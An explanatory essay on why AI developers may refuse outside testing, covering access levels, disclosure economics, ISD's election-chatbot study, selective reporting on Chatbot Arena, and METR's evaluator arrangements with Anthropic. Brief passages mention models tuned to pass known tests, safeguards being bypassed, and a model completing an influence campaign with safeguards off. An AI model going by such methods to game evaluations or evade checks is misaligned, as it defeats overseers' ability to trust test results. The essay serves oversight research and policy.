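# Why AI developers may resist outside testing, and how to assess their products without their cooperation

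## What external assessment is and what it needs from a developer

External assessment of an AI system is testing by people who don't work for the system's developer or answer to it. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or a product that uses one. Journalists, academics, nonprofits and government institutes all do this testing. They may want to know whether a chatbot gives correct information, whether it will help somebody commit a crime, or whether its safeguards work as well as the developer claims. The developer normally runs the system on computers it controls and knows things about how it was built that outsiders can't look up, so how much they can find out depends a good deal on what the developer is willing to share.

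Still, outsiders can test a good deal when the developer shares nothing. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit, tested how well six AI models answer American voters. For each of ten states, they wrote fifteen ordinary questions, on matters like registration and mail-in voting, and five leading questions built around false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026, 400 from each model. They reached five of the models through an API (application programming interface), a paid channel through which a program sends inputs to a model and receives outputs. Meta offers no comparable API, so to test its model, Muse Spark, analysts opened new accounts, made their connection appear to come from the right state, and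 typed in the questions by hand. Seven analysts scored the models' replies to the ordinary questions against full answers that ISD had compiled from official sources.

Twenty-nine percent of the answers to ordinary questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have misled a voter in a way that mattered. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. In Spanish, 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English.

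That procedure required only the access a customer has, which left some doubt about exactly what the team had tested. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that an API may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the app that voters use. They had reason to worry, because Anthropic and Meta had both said that the election safeguards on their chatbots were not part of their APIs, according to Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*. The developers knew whether this was still true in June 2026, but a customer could only guess.

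### Who does the testing

A developer can test its own system or hire a contractor to do it, and an independent outsider can test it without being asked. All three may use much the same techniques. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, suggests looking at who controls which systems the testers examine, what they may ask, and how much of the result is made public.

When the developer tests, it decides all of that. Anthropic reports that its model Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time in the company's own election-related evaluations. ISD tested the same model and rated 64 percent of its English answers to ordinary questions accurate and complete. The figures are compatible because the two organizations chose different questions. ISD measured whether a voter would get a full and correct answer, while Anthropic was concerned with abuse of its models in elections. A developer can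 also run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic switched off its safeguards to see whether its models could carry out a political influence campaign by themselves, and two models completed more than half the tasks.

A contractor adds outside scrutiny, but under terms it has agreed with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes these agreements as typically confidential and drawn up case by case. Developers sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they use. Some evaluators take no fee but still depend on the developer's goodwill for access to a model before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the research group Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

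An independent outsider chooses the systems and the questions and publishes what it likes. It may well be working for money. What counts is whose money. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good paid a firm called Dewey Digital to test seven AI platforms before the November 2026 US elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Dewey Digital was a contractor, but no developer had hired it, so this was external assessment. (The client has interests too, of course, and Bogen's questions about control apply to it just as well.)

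### What a developer can grant or withhold

Outside testers want a developer to give them access to the system, information about it, permission to test it, and freedom to publish what they find. The developer can give any of these and refuse the rest.

Access is the most obvious need. Because Meta had no comparable API, ISD had to use a different procedure for Muse Spark, and it says the results are not directly comparable with the others. Testers also need enough queries and enough time. Developers set rate limits, which cap how many queries a customer can send, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a low cap can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Developers allow outside evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than twenty working days.

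Information covers whatever a tester can't see from the outside, such as the training data, the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives the model), and the results of the developer's own tests. In ISD's study, one sentence from each developer saying whether its API had the same election safeguards as its app would have removed one of the larger uncertainties.

Permission matters because a test can look like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon. A developer can offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to ban or sue testers who act in good faith. A law can also provide this protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both developers and policymakers adopt safe harbors for testers who follow established good practice.

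Freedom to publish tends to decrease as the other three increase. Brundage and colleagues write that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what appears in public. ISD faced no such contractual pressure, and it offers its full dataset to other researchers on request.

A company can withhold all four of these without ever having trained a model. Suppose a toy manufacturer rents a language model through an API and puts it inside a talking bear. The manufacturer writes the instructions that tell the model to be a bear, chooses the filters, and decides whether anyone may look at either. Testing the rented model directly would not settle how the bear talks to a four-year-old. Proof News ran into a small version of this when the same Claude model gave its reporter three different answers, depending on whether the reporter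 used the API or the chatbot. The same goes for a carmaker with a voice assistant in the dashboard, or a company that sells diagnostic software. (If that company sells only to hospitals, most outsiders can't even become customers.)

So "developer" has to include makers of toys, cars and medical software, because a tester who starts from a product on sale has to deal with whoever controls that product. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models or significantly extend what those models can do. They want auditors to focus on these companies because one improvement there reaches many products, and they argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model itself.

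### Degrees of access

Access to a model varies in depth, and the standard names for the different levels come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines three levels and adds a fourth category for what lies outside the model.

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. It is enough to run a set of questions with known answers, as ISD did.

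Grey-box access adds a limited view of a model's inner workings, often its sampling probabilities. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a list of candidates, each with a probability, and a tester with grey-box access can read those probabilities. For Muse Spark's wrong Election Day, the tester could compare the probabilities of "4" and "3" after the word "November". A tester with black-box access can only estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. ISD asked each question once, so it calls the differences between models indicative rather than exact.

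White-box access is full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix the model's behavior), activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and gradients (which show how the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly). It also lets a tester fine-tune the model (train it further), which allows a test that questioning cannot replace. The tester takes a model that refuses to help with something dangerous, trains it a little more on examples of compliance, and sees whether it already had the skill.

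Outside-the-box information consists of documents, data and internal test results about how a system was built and is used. A tester who has the training data can check whether it included the questions from a well-known exam. If it did, a high score on that exam may reflect memory more than ability. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, relied on outside-the-box information when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Deep access to the model does not provide this information. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, a tester who has all the model's weights still can't evaluate the training data. A developer could also share documents with a tester who has never queried the model.

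Black-box access also differs somewhat from a customer's access. A developer can give a tester black-box access to a model months before its release, or to a version with the filters off and the refusals trained out. Charnock and colleagues put people who can test only the commercial product in a separate category below black-box access, partly because a product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do.

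### Assessment without cooperation

A developer may refuse to help for reasons of security, cost or commercial interest. External testers are then limited to assessment without cooperation, which uses only the access, permission and information that any customer has. They work entirely through the public interface, meaning the app, website, device or API that customers use. ISD's study fits this definition, judging by its description of the method.

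A tester works without the developer's cooperation when using the access that customers get, however extensive it is. This includes sampling probabilities if the API returns them to every subscriber, but not a special account with higher limits that the developer grants to approved researchers. The tester can also use published information, including anything the developer told a journalist who then printed it.

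Most outside testers seem to work in roughly this position, by choice or not. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They cite *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, a survey about social impacts that may not describe tests for dangerous capabilities equally well. Brundage and colleagues' own review of current practice, which runs to December 2025, also found that most evaluators get the access of an ordinary user, while a select few get earlier or deeper access. They consider such assessments valuable but insufficient, and argue for giving auditors much more access.

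A tester who works without the developer's cooperation still depends on the developer, which runs the interface and decides which model answers and under what instructions. The developer can change either one overnight. ISD expected that developers might adjust how their products handled election questions as the vote approached, in which case answers collected in June would no longer describe the product voters were using in October. The developer can also see the queries, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows what a black-box test contains can correct the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. It can also close the tester's account. Testers remain dependent on the developer even if they use an intermediary. ISD sent its API queries through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through a single API. This put a second company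 between the tester and the model, but the developer's system still had to supply the answers.

Models with published weights are the exception. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and run it privately, so the developer can't see the queries, swap the model for another, or close the tester's account. The tester also gets white-box access without needing permission. Brundage and colleagues largely set these open-weight models aside because their proposals are meant to get around access problems that open weights often don't present. However, the training data and internal test results stay private unless the developer publishes them too, and if a toy company builds its bear on an open-weight model, the company still decides whether to share the bear's instructions and filters.

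## Why a developer may gain by refusing outside tests

Economists have an argument, more than forty years old, that sellers don't benefit from hiding what they know about their products. The argument often fails, and the ways it fails explain a good deal about why a developer might refuse outside tests. If it held for AI, every developer except the one with the worst model would welcome testers, and hardly anyone would need to assess a product without cooperation.

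### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box holding between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label. The seller cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but can tell less than the whole truth, for instance "at least six apples". A thoughtful buyer will conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer will also assume that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller anticipates this and prints the true number. This happens even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so should be the kind of seller most tempted to mislead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly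 finds that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

The argument also works with many sellers. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers pay the average, 0.5. A seller at 0.8 would get more by publishing a test result, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 0.5. Buyers now know that the silent sellers lie between 0 and 0.5, so they pay them 0.25. Everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 then publishes, and the price paid to silent sellers drops to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

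In theory, sellers disclose their quality voluntarily because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, that quality varies along a single scale, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. These four assumptions probably don't hold for chatbots.

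### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) each worked out what happens if disclosure has a cost. Smith gives the general solution in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and it is very simple when quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If disclosing costs c, a seller of quality x who discloses ends up with x − c. Sellers below some cutoff T won't find that worthwhile and will stay silent. Their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and T, so buyers pay them the average, T/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If c is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.2, and the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent and receive 0.1 each. A seller at 0.15 does better by staying silent, because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

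Smith points out that disclosure shifts money from worse sellers to better ones without raising the average price, so sellers as a group lose whatever they spend on disclosing. In the example, four-fifths of them pay 0.1 to disclose, an average loss of 0.08 per seller. A firm that doesn't yet know how good its product will be would therefore do better to commit to never disclosing. This is a decent argument for refusing all outside testers, provided the company can stick to that policy when it has a good result to report.

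### When some sellers have nothing to show

Dye (1985) returned to the assumption that disclosure is free, but supposed that some sellers have no evidence about their product and cannot prove that they have none.

Take 100 sellers, 50 of them without evidence. Those 50 are silent whatever their quality, and their average is 0.5. The other 50 know their quality and stay silent if it falls below a cutoff T. Since quality is uniform, 50T of them do so, and their average is T/2. Buyers can't tell who is hiding something from who has nothing to show, so they pay the average over all the silent sellers:

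(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T)

This price must equal T, because a seller at the cutoff is indifferent between silence and disclosure. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Buyers can't tell the roughly 21 silent sellers who have evidence from the 50 who have none, so one of the 21 with a product worth 0.05 gets 0.41 for it.

If only one seller in ten lacks evidence, the cutoff falls to about 0.24, so fewer sellers gain by staying silent as testing becomes normal. At present, a customer often can't tell whether a developer has never checked how its product answers a four-year-old, or has checked and disliked the results. A developer that disliked its results can preserve this uncertainty by refusing outside tests.

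How much a customer should worry about a refusal depends on the reason for it. The average quality of silent sellers is 0.1 in the cost example and 0.41 when half of all sellers have no evidence, compared with 0.5 for all sellers.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find may discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. This seems to be because buyers interpret silence differently under the two rules. If sellers may keep results to themselves, a silent seller could be hiding a bad result. If the law requires them to publish, buyers infer that a silent seller never ran the test, and they assume average quality.

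*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that have to pay to learn how risky their products are. Firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because testing is a better investment if they can hide a bad result, but they then hide some of what they learn. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back on studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds the same trade-off with stricter enforcement, which makes firms report less selectively but also search less.

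These models are about a firm's own tests, but they also apply to outside tests. A developer that admits an outside tester who is free to publish accepts something close to a duty to disclose, whereas a private test lets it withhold the results. So a developer can sensibly test its own product a great deal and still refuse outside testers.

### Buyers who trust silence too much

All of this assumes that buyers reason well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in laboratory games where one player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence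 unless they got repeated feedback.

Most users of a chatbot get little feedback of this kind. A voter who receives an incomplete answer about mail-in ballots may never find out it was incomplete, and is even less likely to connect it with a test the developer declined. A hospital that buys software every few years and tracks its errors has a better chance of learning. The experiments didn't involve AI, so they can't show how trusting AI customers are, but they make it plausible that a developer selling to the public loses little by refusing tests.

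### Bad publicity and the choice of results

AI developers have several reasons to refuse outside tests, some legitimate and some self-serving. A reason is legitimate if a customer who learned of it would accept it, and self-serving if it works only if customers don't know it.

Refusing tests for fear of bad publicity is self-serving, because customers are better off knowing that a chatbot gets Election Day wrong. Even a good result can be unwelcome, because buyers may then expect the developer to disclose the next score, which could be lower. Information about one product can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason all cigarette makers, including those with less harmful cigarettes, have been reluctant to discuss long-term harm.

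Some of the clearest evidence that AI developers manage what the public sees comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard they were eager to join. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organizers let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that from January to March 2025 Meta tested 27 versions, Google ten and Amazon seven.

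Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. With 27 equal versions and normally distributed errors, the highest score averages about two standard errors above the true value. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants and keeping the best added about 100 points to the score.

The leaderboard's organizers dispute how much this matters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promises to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and argues that the selection bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. New votes should remove the effect of luck, but they don't reveal the scores a provider discarded, and they don't help if the provider tuned the winning version to please voters. Meta later acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimized for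 the benchmark, according to The Decoder, and the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it.

Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the project after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. Their estimates therefore call for some caution, though Meta's acknowledgement doesn't depend on them. Meta took part in an outside test that let it choose which result to show, rather than refusing to be tested, which is roughly what one would expect from the disclosure models.

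### Liability for a known flaw

Once a tester has reported a flaw in writing, the developer can't claim it didn't know about it. If the developer sells the product unchanged and somebody gets hurt, the report may become evidence in court. The developer can reduce that risk by fixing the flaws testers find or by refusing to let them test. Customers would not accept the second approach, so refusing for this reason is self-serving.

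How strong the motive is depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take proper care, and what it knew can matter a lot. Under strict liability it pays however careful it was, so ignorance gives it no defense. Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers get compensation either way and stop caring about the information. (This works better for a faulty toaster than for an injury that money can't repair.)

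*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the threat of lawsuits over hidden bad news also discourages companies from disclosing good news, presumably because silence starts to look reassuring. The paper still concludes that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

Evidence is easy to find in other industries but thinner for AI. Polinsky and Shavell mention litigation over non-disclosure against makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. For AI, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that developers may keep training data private partly to defend themselves against copyright claims or data-handling complaints. They present this as an incentive and don't document a developer acting on it. The same data may contain personal information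 that privacy law forbids the developer to hand over, so an outsider would have trouble telling self-protection from legal compliance.

### Trade secrets, copying and misuse

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to refuse outside tests. OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-3 when it published that model, but withheld GPT-4's, citing "the competitive landscape". Bucknall and colleagues explain what developers could lose. According to a 2024 estimate, the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who steals the weights benefits from that spending. Better methods are valuable too, since algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to another 2024 estimate.

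Still, secrecy is a reason to limit only some kinds of access, and developers can invoke it too broadly. A tester who asks a chatbot about voter registration doesn't need to know the model's architecture. Deeper tests may require sensitive information, but Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely show such information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

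Competitors can also copy a model without seeing inside it. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a tester's results are a collection of outputs. A customer could accept a developer's wish to prevent this, and the worry is evidently real, since some developers' terms of service forbid using outputs to train a rival model. The objection is weak against a small test like ISD's, whose 400 answers per model wouldn't help a competitor much. It is stronger when a tester wants millions of answers, or the probabilities behind each word, which outsiders can use to infer parts of a model's architecture.

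Somebody may also misuse a published flaw. If a tester finds a phrase that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, publishing the phrase helps people who want to make one. Bucknall and colleagues note that leaked details of a model's safeguards could make them easier to bypass. Most customers would accept a delay in publication while the developer repairs the flaw. Permanent silence is harder to defend, because attackers may find the flaw independently and customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Many findings, such as that a chatbot gives incomplete advice on mail-in voting, are of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

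### When both sides have something to hide

Testers also have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues say a privacy problem exists when one party requires information that the other wants to keep private. They call it a mutual privacy problem when this is true in both directions. "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances that what it provides is accurate.

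Testers usually need to protect the test itself most, because if the questions reach the developer, they may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and a good score will then mean much less. A test hosted on the developer's own computers is hard to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that the organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions to keep the fully private ones off the company's servers. Exposure can raise scores considerably. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

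Suppose a tester wants to examine a model's weights for signs that it could help with a cyberattack. The developer wants to monitor the test in case the weights leak. The tester doesn't want to be monitored, because the test contains sensitive material and the developer could train the model to pass it. Both have good reasons, so they may fail to agree even if neither has anything embarrassing to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements handle this conflict badly, especially for the tester, and they look to cryptography and specialized hardware for solutions. Until those solutions exist, some tests will be refused without either side being at fault.

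The argument applies much less to tests of a product on sale, because the developer gives testers only what it already gives customers. The tester's main worry in these tests is that the developer can read the questions.

### Delay, cost and poor tests

Outside testing before release takes time, and a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A customer might accept this as a reason to test a minor update quickly, but hardly as a reason to rush out something dangerous, so the motive is partly legitimate and partly self-serving. Outside evaluators got only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests the company was in a hurry but could have other explanations. This motive doesn't apply once the product is on sale, because outside testing can no longer delay its release.

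Cost is a legitimate reason to refuse outside tests, but it is easy to exaggerate. Setting up a secure room where testers can inspect weights may be expensive, especially for a small company, but answering a tester's question about safeguards takes one email. In the cost model, a moderate cost keeps only the worst sellers silent, which helps somewhat in judging the excuse. If a large developer says its product is excellent but it can't afford to let anyone check, a customer should wonder whether it has another reason.

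A developer may also distrust the tests. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, and two years later Brundage and colleagues said the standards for working with outside assessors were still at an early stage. Results can depend heavily on how a tester words the questions. A developer that expects a careless test and an alarming headline has a legitimate complaint. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

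The complaint that a test's methods are imperfect becomes self-serving when a company raises it only against tests it does badly on. Chatbot Arena had many faults, according to Singh and colleagues, but large developers competed hard to top it, so they don't seem to mind imperfect methods when the results are flattering.

### Google's case for shallow tests

A developer can accept tests that reveal little and resist those that reveal more. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google lobbied against direct access to source code. It claimed that there would always be better ways of verifying an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing. Input/output auditing is another name for black-box testing. Casper and colleagues, who report the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

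Google's 2021 lobbying statement is partly right. A language model's source code reveals little about how the model will answer a question, because the behavior depends mostly on the weights, and ISD could count wrong answers about elections without seeing either. But the word "always" goes too far, because questioning a model can't replace fine-tuning it or searching its training data. A single lobbying statement from 2021 also isn't good evidence of what Google or any other developer wants now, though it does show a major developer recommending the kind of test that would require it to reveal least.

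Economic theory gives a reason to expect this preference. *Test Design*, by Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz, concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate in markets where sellers choose how to test their products. A planner acting for society would set a higher standard than sellers do. Buyers of AI products might therefore see many certificates and still learn little from them.

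Google's argument that input/output auditing is the better method helps outsiders with ordinary accounts, because the company can less easily object when they carry out such an audit.

### When openness pays

Developers also have reasons to let testers in, especially if they have yet to earn customers' trust. Dranove and Jin repeat the conventional wisdom that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in America in the 1970s. An unknown developer with a good model is in a similar position today. A famous developer has less to gain, because customers already assume that its product is good, and any surprise in the results is more likely to be bad.

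Insurers can put pressure on developers that individual customers can't. An insurer wants to know how risky a product is, and it can charge more or refuse cover if the maker won't help it find out. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which charged a fee to test electrical devices and report on their safety. Makers of good equipment used it to stand out from inferior competitors. Insurers have this leverage only if developers need insurance that covers AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the AI companies they buy from to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

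Procurement can put even more pressure on sellers, because a large buyer can refuse to deal with an untested seller. In the cost example, with c at 0.1, a silent seller received 0.1 and the cutoff was 0.2. If buyers won't purchase an untested product at any price, a silent seller receives nothing, and disclosure pays for every seller above 0.1. In Dye's example, sellers with evidence would gain nothing by withholding it, and those without it would have a reason to get some. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing into their purchasing rules, most strictly for uses such as health and defense. As of January 2026 this was a proposal, and it would do little for people who use a chatbot at home.

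Finally, outsiders find flaws that a developer would like to fix. This is a strong reason to have a product tested but a weaker reason to let the tester publish, since a contractor under a confidentiality agreement can find the same flaws. If outsiders can find a flaw through the public interface, refusing to cooperate conceals much less, and the developer may lose its chance to correct the tester's mistakes or to fix the product before customers read about the flaw.

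## What developers ask for in return for access

A developer that gives outside testers access usually sets conditions. It may choose the testers, pay them, decide how long they have and what they can examine, watch them work, and cut parts of what they write. Testers who accept these conditions can learn things no customer could. Testers who care more about choosing their own questions and publishing all their findings may be better off using an ordinary customer account.

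The conditions vary even within one company. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow question, and the evaluator can publish only with its approval. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make them remove certain kinds of information. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, has deeper access but no more freedom to publish than those in the middle tier.

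### Choosing and paying the assessor

A developer that picks its own assessors can influence the results without asking for changes to any report. It can invite people whose methods it likes and not invite back those whose findings embarrassed it. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because assessors who were never given access have no report to publish.

Still, the assessors developers invite sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey the report relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. This is some evidence, though from only one company and one assessor, that developers don't automatically drop assessors who criticize them.

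Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The second objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic could dismiss even a scrupulously honest assessor.

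METR took no payment for the assessment of Anthropic it published in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, and used them mostly to analyze data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

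Under a different arrangement, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No such fund exists yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of an evaluator's needs, and counts financial dependence on the company being evaluated as a breach of it. Accenture is large enough to argue that it doesn't depend on any one client. But 春夏冬 reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture would have a lot to lose if the relationship broke down.

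### Time, scope and supervision

Assessors who are given access can sometimes investigate in depth. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. For an earlier review, the biosecurity group SecureBio received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than seventy of its follow-up questions over two months.

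The developer decides the limits of this access. Anthropic withholds customer data, anything covered by lawyer–client privilege, and information about the architecture of its models. It says that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and could leak secrets by accident, and that architecture is risky to share and usually not very relevant to risk. Anthropic says it will share architectural details, with internal approval, when they are highly relevant. This seems reasonable, but the company decides what is relevant, and an assessor can't easily argue that something it hasn't seen is important.

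Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who say that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees observe the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may speak less frankly in an interview if a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies makes it harder for one person to compare them, though an organization with enough staff can send separate teams. Such comparisons are useful, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

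Evaluators can also protect secrets without a chaperone. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Anthropic's contract separates the six METR employees from the rest of METR. These measures can't rule out a leak, but neither can a chaperone, since evaluators can remember what they saw.

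### The dispute over publication in October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies said they were worried that findings could reveal trade secrets.

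*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. It also reports that on October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had planned this all along, conceded during negotiations, or wanted to settle the matter once it became news.

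Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large. Reuters also saw one contract stating that the companies already using that contract let evaluators publish confidential details without consent, which suggests that at least some developers accept much looser terms.

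Anthropic's reply supports part of the story, since a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. A developer can correct factual errors without holding a veto, even though new firms may well make more of them. Anthropic's claim about familiar evaluators is also a little generous. When METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under older terms, Anthropic had the right to block publication and to cut any passage. It used neither right, and METR said its conclusions didn't change in the exchanges before publication.

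Under the current terms, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed beforehand, and Anthropic has the final say on whether something belongs in a category. METR may tell readers if it disagrees. Another person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an assessor needs to judge risk.

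### What METR had to leave out

That overlap caused trouble three weeks later. METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

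Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions but that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

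Readers were told that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. But readers who find 1.4 more convincing can't examine most of the evidence that led METR to settle on about two.

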